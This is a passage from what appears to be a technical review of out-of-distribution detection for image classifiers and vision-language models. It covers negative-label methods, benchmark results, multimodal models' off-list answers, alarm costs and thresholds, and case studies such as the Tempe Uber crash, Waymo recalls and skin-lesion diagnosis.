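They tested it on photographs that each showed at least one new class beside one known class, and counted these as in-distribution. Average FPR95 fell from 74.0% with MCM to 62.2%. A larger $\lambda$ makes the detector more likely to accept such pictures. A user would raise $\lambda$ to have the picture of the flying fox with the oranges accepted as "orange", or lower it to have the picture flagged because of the flying fox.

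### Adding names for other things

MCM compares a picture only with known names, so the closest of them can win easily even if a better name exists. NegLabel, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, adds $M$ names for other things, called negative labels. The score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the known names:

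$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s_i/\tau) + \sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp(n_m/\tau)}$$

Here $n_m$ is the image's similarity to the $m$-th negative label. CLIP's similarities are typically about 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for others, so the formula needs a low temperature to magnify the differences. With $\tau = 0.01$, a difference of 0.03 becomes a factor of $e^3$, or about 20.

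Suppose the known names are "weasel", "goose" and "teapot", and "tayra" is the only negative label. A tayra is a relative of the weasel and isn't in ImageNet-1K. With these invented similarities, MCM can't separate the two animals, but NegLabel can:

| Picture | Weasel | Goose | Teapot | Tayra | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.28 | over 99.9% | 95% |
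| Tayra | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.31 | over 99.9% | 5% |

If the negative label were "cathedral", with a similarity of 0.15, the picture of the tayra would score over 99.9% on NegLabel too. A negative label lowers the score much only if it fits the unfamiliar object about as well as the closest known label does.

Jiang and colleagues took nouns and adjectives from WordNet and kept the 10,000 least similar to the known class names as "negative labels", aiming for words that known images would rarely match. They support the method with an argument based on how many negative labels each image matches. Suppose each label matches 1% of known images and 2% of unfamiliar ones, independently of the others. With 100 labels, known images average one match and unfamiliar images average two, so the groups are hard to tell apart. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 200, with standard deviations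 of only about 10 and 14, so the groups are much easier to separate.

Real names aren't independent, and labels added later are less useful. On the four older test sets, average FPR95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 labels to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 31.7% with 50,000, compared with 43.9% for MCM. *NegRefine* (2025) identifies proper nouns and subcategories of known classes as two kinds of harmful label. CLIP tends to score specific names higher than general ones, so a negative label such as "chanterelle" could take similarity away from the known class "mushroom" on a picture that shows both.

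To limit the effect of such accidents, Jiang and colleagues split the labels into 100 groups and average the groups' scores. This lowered FPR95 by about three points, but it would also weaken the effect of a single well-chosen name. If only the group containing "tayra" matched the animal, the other 99 groups would keep its average score near 99%.

*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the extra names. Its method, EOE, applies softmax to both lists together. The score is the largest probability on the known list minus a quarter of the largest probability on the new list. In the example above, the weasel would score 0.94 and the tayra −0.19.

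EOE was motivated by the finding that CLIP detects unfamiliar things much better when it is given their true names. With bird species as the known classes and photographs of places as the unfamiliar ones, FPR95 was 6.7% with MCM, 0.3% with the true names and 0.4% with EOE. That test was too easy to show much, since using the largest similarity without any extra names also gave 0.4%.

### The experiment on Fi-ImageNet-1K

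Rozumnyi and colleagues ran a much harder test with eight image-text models on Fi-ImageNet-1K. Each of its photographs has a specific name outside the 1,000 classes, so they could also supply the true names.

They compared several lists. One contained 5,000 WordNet names chosen by Jiang and colleagues' method. For another, they asked the language model GPT-5.4 to name, for each known class, 20 things that people could easily confuse with it in a photograph. The prompt gave "dutch shepherd" as an example for German shepherd and "ticket kiosk" for cash machine. After removing names and synonyms of known classes, they had about 19,600 of these near siblings. The EOE list had only 500 names, also written by GPT-5.4.

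The table gives FPR95. The first column uses the best of seven scores without extra names, including MCM and GL-MCM.

| Model | No extra names | WordNet | EOE | Near siblings | WordNet and siblings | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0% | 80.2% | 79.7% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 84.0% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 63.3% | 62.9% | 21.5% |
| MetaCLIP2-H/14 | 76.3% | 77.3% | 69.0% | 55.1% | 56.8% | 9.2% |
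| SigLIP2-g | 71.8% | 68.9% | 64.6% | 51.3% | 51.2% | 6.0% |
| Mean of all eight | 77.8% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

WordNet names helped by only three points on average and made two of the eight models worse. This fits the tayra example, because a method that selects names far from "weasel" is unlikely to choose "tayra". The near siblings improved every model by at least 13 points. With them, seven of the eight models had a lower FPR95 than DINOv3-7B, the best of the supervised classifiers (64.4%).

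The comparison may somewhat favour GPT-5.4's names, because the annotators who selected the photographs had GPT-5.4's descriptions to help them name the objects. Objects that GPT-5.4 could name were therefore probably more likely to be included. This can't be the main reason the siblings did well, though, because EOE used the same language model and did much worse.

Replacing the near siblings with the true names lowered the mean error from 58.6% to 13.8% (last column). Within each row, the image features and the known names are the same, and all the lists except EOE's use the same formula. The features must therefore contain enough information to separate most of these objects from the known classes, and most of the difficulty is that the detector lacks the right words to compare them with. Li and colleagues and Balachandran found a similar gap when they gave a simple classifier examples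 of the novel class.

Rozumnyi and colleagues attribute the 45-point gap to vocabulary coverage, because the lists leave out names that matter. Extra wrong names may also contribute, since the sibling list has thousands that fit nothing in the test but can still draw similarity away from images of known classes. The true list has 522 names, and all of them fit something in the test. When the team pooled ten lists from GPT-5.4 and used about 74 siblings per class, FPR95 rose to 60.9%. Adding the 522 true names to the 19,600 siblings would show how much of the gap comes from missing names alone.

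The 13.8% error rate is best read as an estimate of how well these models and this formula could do with an ideal vocabulary. No one could deploy the detector that achieved it, because Rozumnyi and colleagues had to know what was in the test photographs to build the list. Ming and colleagues had already objected to an earlier method on these grounds, since the names of unfamiliar things are usually unavailable in advance.

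### ImageNet-O and other test sets

The best list depends on how close the unfamiliar things are to the known classes. The next table gives Rozumnyi and colleagues' mean FPR95 for the same eight image-text models. The last column gives the mean for eight supervised classifiers. Each supervised result uses the best of 21 scores, chosen after the test.

| Test set | WordNet | Near siblings | Both | True names | Supervised classifiers |
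|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 57.6% | 53.4% | 47.6% | 19.0% | 34.2% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% | 27.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% | 36.6% |
| Textures | 66.4% | 72.4% | 67.9% | 7.5% | 24.9% |
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | – | 5.0% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% | 69.7% |

On ImageNet-O, the two lists together did six points better than the siblings alone and ten points better than WordNet alone, so they seem to cover different photographs. MCM, which uses neither list, had an FPR95 of 60.8%. With true names the FPR95 was 19.0%, about what an ideal detector would score, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in a fifth of the photographs. The match may be partly accidental. If "pickle" is on the list of true names, a detector will tend to reject a picture of a pickled cucumber, and this counts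 as a success on the test.

WordNet did best on plants, probably because it contains many plant names. The siblings did badly there because few of them are plants unlike anything in ImageNet-1K. Supervised classifiers beat every practical list on four of the six sets, so extra names are not a general replacement for good image features. Their clearest advantage is on Fi-ImageNet-1K.

The wording of a prompt to a language model can affect how many unfamiliar images a detector misses. On Fi-ImageNet-1K, EOE's prompt for other objects of the same kind gave an FPR95 of 70.2%, but its prompt for lookalikes from other domains gave 83.4%, worse than MCM. On photographs of places the order reversed, with 66.9% for the first prompt and 54.4% for the second. Results for the first prompt also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points on Fi-ImageNet-1K, so a designer who generated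 only one list could get a result that much better or worse than average.

### Models that can name an object freely

A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. It can write "tayra" or "none of these" without a prepared list of names for other things. But a model that can recognise an object may still not reliably answer "none of these" when the object is missing from a given list.

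*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* provides evidence on both. It gave several models all 1,000 class names and told them to choose one. It then counted how often the answer was not on the list, and compared this across 31,250 relabelled ImageNet photographs, of which 1,345 had no valid label. The figures in the middle column below are calculated from the paper's overall rates.

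| Model | Off-list answers, known object present | Off-list answers, no known object |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.1% | 42.5% |

Every model gave off-list answers more often when no name on the list applied, even though the instructions forbade such answers. Off-list answers are a weak signal that an image contains no known object. If a system rejected every image for which GPT-4o gave an off-list answer, it would accept about 95% of the images with a known object and 84% of those without one, an FPR95 of about 84%. Only 13% of GPT-4o's off-list answers were for images with no known object.

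These rates probably understate what the models could do if they were allowed to decline. The images without a valid label are also an imperfect sample of unfamiliar objects, since many turn out to be ambiguous on review. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

Many off-list answers on known images are other words for a listed class. The researchers therefore used a text encoder to replace each off-list answer with the most similar listed name, which gave the right class for 39% of Qwen3-VL's off-list answers. This improves accuracy but removes any sign that an object is new. For example, GPT-4o labeled one photograph of a bird "seagull", which isn't an ImageNet-1K class. Replacing that label with the most similar listed name would produce an ordinary classification, and a possible detection would be lost.

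Shorter lists seem to make the problem worse. With four options, the researchers observed no off-list answers. One version of this test offered the original ImageNet label and three random classes, but according to the relabelled set, the original label was wrong for 88 of the 625 photographs. GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time overall, so it must have chosen a wrong label for at least 97% of those 88. This was often a sensible guess, because a wrong label such as a similar breed of dog is still closer than three random classes, but nothing in the answers showed that the right label was missing.

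Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested refusal directly in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*. They used three kinds of unsolvable question: those missing the correct option, those whose options are all unrelated to the question, and those that don't fit the picture. The first kind is closest to ImageNet-O. LLaVA-1.5 did adequately on ordinary questions but was markedly weak at declining unsolvable ones. Most of the models they tested, including GPT-4V and LLaVA-Next-34B, also struggled to some extent.

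The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) treats this task as an extension of OOD detection and stresses that a good model must still answer the solvable questions. Otherwise, a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. *CLIP-UP* (2025) presents a lightweight CLIP-based module meant to give existing models the ability to decline unsolvable questions.

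Rozumnyi and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5.4 that comes close to a fair test for ImageNet. It lists all 1,000 classes but lets the model say that none applies and give its own specific name. They used the answers as evidence for their annotators, not as a detector. Turning the prompt into a test would require counting how often the model wrongly rejects the listed classes for known objects and how often it correctly rejects them for new ones. Comparing it with other detectors at 95% acceptance would also require a confidence score, because a plain answer provides no threshold to adjust.

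Even when a free-form answer names the object, it can be hard to decide whether the object belongs to a listed class. "Seagull" is not a listed class, but "German shepherd puppy" is an example of one, and "pickle" fits one only if a pickle counts as a cucumber.

### What "unseen" means for a model trained on the web

CLIP was probably trained on many captioned photographs of the sun, so it is odd to call the photosphere an unseen class. Ming and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the known classes as those listed in the task, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. This definition is easy to apply, and it suits anyone whose system can only act on the listed classes.

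Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that categories are the wrong way to define what counts as out-of-distribution for image-text models. Web data have no fixed list of classes, and most developers don't publish their training data, so nobody can verify that a category is absent from it. They propose asking instead whether training taught the model enough about a particular instance. Their benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about images in which an object has little to do with the rest of the scene or takes an unusual form. The ten models they tested did notably worse on these images than on ordinary ones, even though the categories were common.

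Their objection is a sound criticism of claims that a class is new to a web-trained model. But their replacement benchmark measures something else, because a familiar object in an odd place or shape is still a known object under ImageNet-O's definition, and a model should recognise it. They also used contrastive models like CLIP to help select the images, choosing ones that these models matched poorly with the object's name. Like ImageNet-O's filter, this selection makes the benchmark hard, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary images.

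Ming and colleagues' definition is enough for a system with a fixed list, as long as nobody treats the results as evidence about things new to the model itself. Adding a true name such as "tayra" to the list works only if the model has already learned what a tayra looks like. For a species first described after training, the name alone might give the model almost no information, and the 13.8% figure doesn't indicate how well detection would work.

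## What missed novelty costs a deployed system

If a detector accepts an unfamiliar image, the rest of the system acts on a label that can't be right. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) treat this as one case of a wider problem, in which a machine learning system may perform badly when conditions change and give no sign of it. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident mistakes on noisy ones. A classifier might also give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the image for a doctor. A safety check can make the same kind of confident mistake if it depends on a trained network, such as one that judges whether a route is clear.

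Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argue in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that powerful AI systems will need the kind of caution found in nuclear power plants and air traffic control. Detectors would warn operators of hazards. They would need to catch most hazards while raising few false alarms, because people who get too many alarms stop responding to them (alarm fatigue).

### What happens to a rejected image

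A system can pass a rejected image to a person, move to a safe state, or decline to answer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists the first two as the main uses of anomaly detection. Declining does little harm in an app that names plants, because the user only misses out on an answer. A safe state is harder to find for a machine in motion. A car that stops in a traffic lane is still a hazard, and an aircraft about to land can't stop.

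Human review takes time, so the system also needs something safe to do while it waits. Reviewers may also get many cases at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut in December 2025 that affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's account, quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. But so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the traffic jams.

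Dark traffic lights were not a new class for these cars, but unfamiliar objects can also reach many systems at once. If a retail chain's classifier has no class for a new product, every branch may start rejecting pictures of it in the same week.

### When novelty is rare

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 images, 1% of which show something novel, and its threshold accepts 95% of the images of known classes. The table compares a perfect detector with two others. One has an FPR95 of 12%, which is about what EVA02-L achieved on the cleaned ImageNet-O sample, and the other has an FPR95 of 65%, which is EVA02-L's result on Fi-ImageNet-1K.

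| | FPR95 of 12% | FPR95 of 65% | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel images caught | 8,800 | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Novel images missed | 1,200 | 6,500 | 0 |
| Known images rejected | 49,500 | 49,500 | 49,500 |
| Total alarms | 58,300 | 53,000 | 59,500 |
| Share of alarms that are novel | 15% | 6.6% | 17% |

Even a perfect score would produce mostly false alarms, because this threshold always rejects 5% of known images. At 30 seconds per alarm, the first detector would create about 490 hours of review work, most of it spent on known objects.

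Without a detector, 1% of the images the system accepts would be novel. The first detector would reduce that share to 0.13%, but the second would reduce it only to 0.69%. On images as hard as those in Fi-ImageNet-1K, a detector would therefore raise 53,000 alarms and remove only about a third of the novel images the system would otherwise accept.

These figures depend on how common novel images are. If 0.1% of images were novel, under 2% of the first detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 66% if 10% were novel.

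### Choosing a threshold when errors have unequal costs

The 95% threshold is a convention for comparing detectors, and it takes no account of what each error costs. Let $r$ be the cost of handling one alarm and $m$ the cost of acting on a wrong label for a novel image. If an image has probability $p$ of being novel, accepting it costs $p \times m$ on average, so the system should reject it when

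$$p > \frac{r}{m}$$

If reviewing a rejected image costs $1 and a wrong label costs $100, the system should reject any image with more than a 1% chance of being novel. When 1% of all images are novel, it should reject every image whose score is more common among novel images than among known ones. This rule could easily reject far more than 5% of known images.

The same costs determine whether a detector with a fixed threshold is worth using. In the example above, the first detector raises 58,300 alarms to catch 8,800 novel images, so it is worth using if a wrong label costs at least 6.6 times as much as a review. For the second, a wrong label must cost at least 15 times as much. These ratios are averages over all the alarms. Images just below the threshold are less likely to be novel than the other rejected images, so a detector can be worth using overall and still reject too many images.

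A designer usually can't know $p$ in advance because it depends on how common novel images are and what scores they get. A practical alternative is to set the threshold by the number of alarms that staff can handle. If they could review only about 10,000 of the million images, the threshold would have to accept roughly 99% of known images, and the detector would miss a larger share of novel images than its FPR95. The designer can then check whether the remaining errors are tolerable under several guesses about how common novel images are.

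### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle under the control of Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the system had labelled her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
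| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The situation was unfamiliar to the system, which was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and never labelled the woman a pedestrian. She was not a novel object in ImageNet-O's sense, because the system had a class for pedestrians.

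Unlike an ImageNet classifier, this system had a label for unknown objects, "other", and it used that label more than five seconds before the impact. But the software treated "other" objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so a moving person appeared stationary again after each new label. A better detection score would probably not have helped by itself, because the software treated unknown objects as harmless.

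Concern about false alarms made things worse. When the system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because a false alarm could cause an extreme and unnecessary manoeuvre. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, with no alert to the operator. When it ended, the system still didn't brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that could prevent a collision, not just soften it.

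The operator was the main safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash. The car's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three.

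### Robotaxis in 2026

Recent cases also involve unfamiliar situations more than unfamiliar objects. Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A recall of 3,791 driving systems followed in May. NHTSA's notice (2026) describes the fault as software that might slow the car and then drive it into standing water. The slowing suggests that the software had detected something about the road. If so, the failure was at least partly in how it responded, as in Tempe.

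In June, another notice from NHTSA (2026) covered 3,871 systems that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. Quartz (2026) attributes this to software that sometimes failed to detect closure signs and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Neither cause requires an object from a new class, since the first is a failure to recognise something familiar and the second is a poor decision.

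Waymo issued another recall in November over closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. California regulators had banned its cars from freeways earlier that month. One car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

These recalls show that unusual conditions still cause failures in a large commercial fleet. They are weak evidence about how often a car confidently mislabels an object it has never seen, because a driving system can fail in any of these ways even if it labels every object correctly.

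### Skin conditions outside the listed diagnoses

Medical images are a closer parallel to ImageNet-O, because a patient can have a condition that the classifier has no label for. The ISIC 2019 challenge tested this with photographs of skin lesions. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that the 25,331 training images cover eight diagnoses, but 2,047 of the 8,238 test images belong to an "unknown" category absent from training.

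A classifier that always chose one of the eight diagnoses would be wrong about all 2,047 images, so its accuracy on the full test could not exceed 75%. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* left these images out because its method was designed for the eight known diagnoses. This is fair for comparing methods on those diagnoses, but the accuracy applies only if someone has already ruled out every other condition.

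Unknown lesions are so common in this test that false alarms are no longer the main problem. If a detector had an FPR95 of 65% here, about 70% of its alarms would be correct. But it would accept about 1,330 unknown lesions, which would make up 18% of the images it accepted. The organisers chose the mix of images, so a clinic might see many more or fewer unlisted conditions. The test also doesn't measure harm to patients, which depends on what doctors do with the labels.

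### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object that novelty is the wrong target. A user wants to avoid wrong labels, whatever causes them. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for image $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, their ideal monitor accepts exactly the images in

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

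They call this set the model's scope. A novelty detector can differ from the ideal monitor by rejecting an unusual image that the classifier labels correctly, such as a very bright photograph of a cat, or by accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong.

To measure the difference, they simulated a perfect novelty detector on small pictures of objects and house numbers. In most of the 18 tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on known classes. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered pictures of known objects.

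The 7% figure depends on how many novel images a test contains, and the objection is much stronger when there are few. Suppose the classifier labels 85% of the known images correctly in the stream of 1,000,000 images. It then makes 148,500 errors on known images and 10,000 on novel ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch all 10,000 errors on novel images but miss those on known images, which are 94% of the total.

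Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that those best at detecting novelty were not always best at detecting errors. A monitor that learns the normal range of features from training images caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, when it learned only from images that the classifier had labelled correctly. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds for monitors, also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions. Lin and colleagues describe a general shift in research from detecting new classes to detecting failures.

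The best reply starts with Guérin and colleagues' own concession that a classifier can never be right about a new class, so rejecting one is never a mistake. Errors on new classes may also do more harm. If a classifier confuses two breeds of terrier, the label is still roughly right, but there may be no limit to how misleading its label for an unlisted object is. Engineers can estimate the error rate on known classes from labelled test images, but they have no such estimate for classes that nobody anticipated.

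Some of the same researchers later argued for using both kinds of monitor. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three on a network that locates the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the system was designed for. Another checked for unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges in the image, and the third checked whether the network's logits fell within the range seen for correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The middle columns give percentages of all images:

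| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image appearance | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Logits | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught almost half the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 8.2 of the 9.7 points of error they caught. The appearance monitor did barely better than chance on these images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

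The appearance monitor was more useful on damaged images. With mild random noise, the network made errors on 31.9% of images. The appearance monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting practically every image, while the logit monitor caught just 3.9 of the 31.9 percentage points. This supports using a separate check on the input, because damage that makes a network fail can also make a monitor that relies on it fail. The test didn't include new classes of object, and the appearance monitor was deliberately simple, so the results are weak evidence about the scores used with ImageNet-O.

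*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal features include the ones its answer normally depends on, and discarding the answer if they don't. This could catch a confident wrong answer even when the image looks ordinary. It would probably still accept the label "sea lion" for a fur seal, because a fur seal has the features that label depends on.

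Selective prediction is one way to apply error detection. The classifier answers only when its score is high enough, and the designer judges it by its coverage (the share of images it answers) and its error rate on those images. Any novel image it answers counts as an error, the same as a misclassified image from a familiar class.

The choice between the two aims can change which score is better. Suppose two scores each reject 50,000 of the million images. Score A catches 8,800 novel images and 6,180 errors on known ones, while score B catches 3,500 novel images and 30,000 errors on known ones. The error rate on the remaining images is 15.1% with A and 13.2% with B, so B is better for selective prediction, even though it lets through 5,300 more novel images. A is better if an error on a novel image does more than about 4.5 times as much harm as an error on a known one.

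A system that uses selective prediction still needs to be tested on novel images. If a designer measures a 13% error rate using only known classes, that rate will hold in deployment only as long as new classes remain rare or the system rejects them based on their scores.
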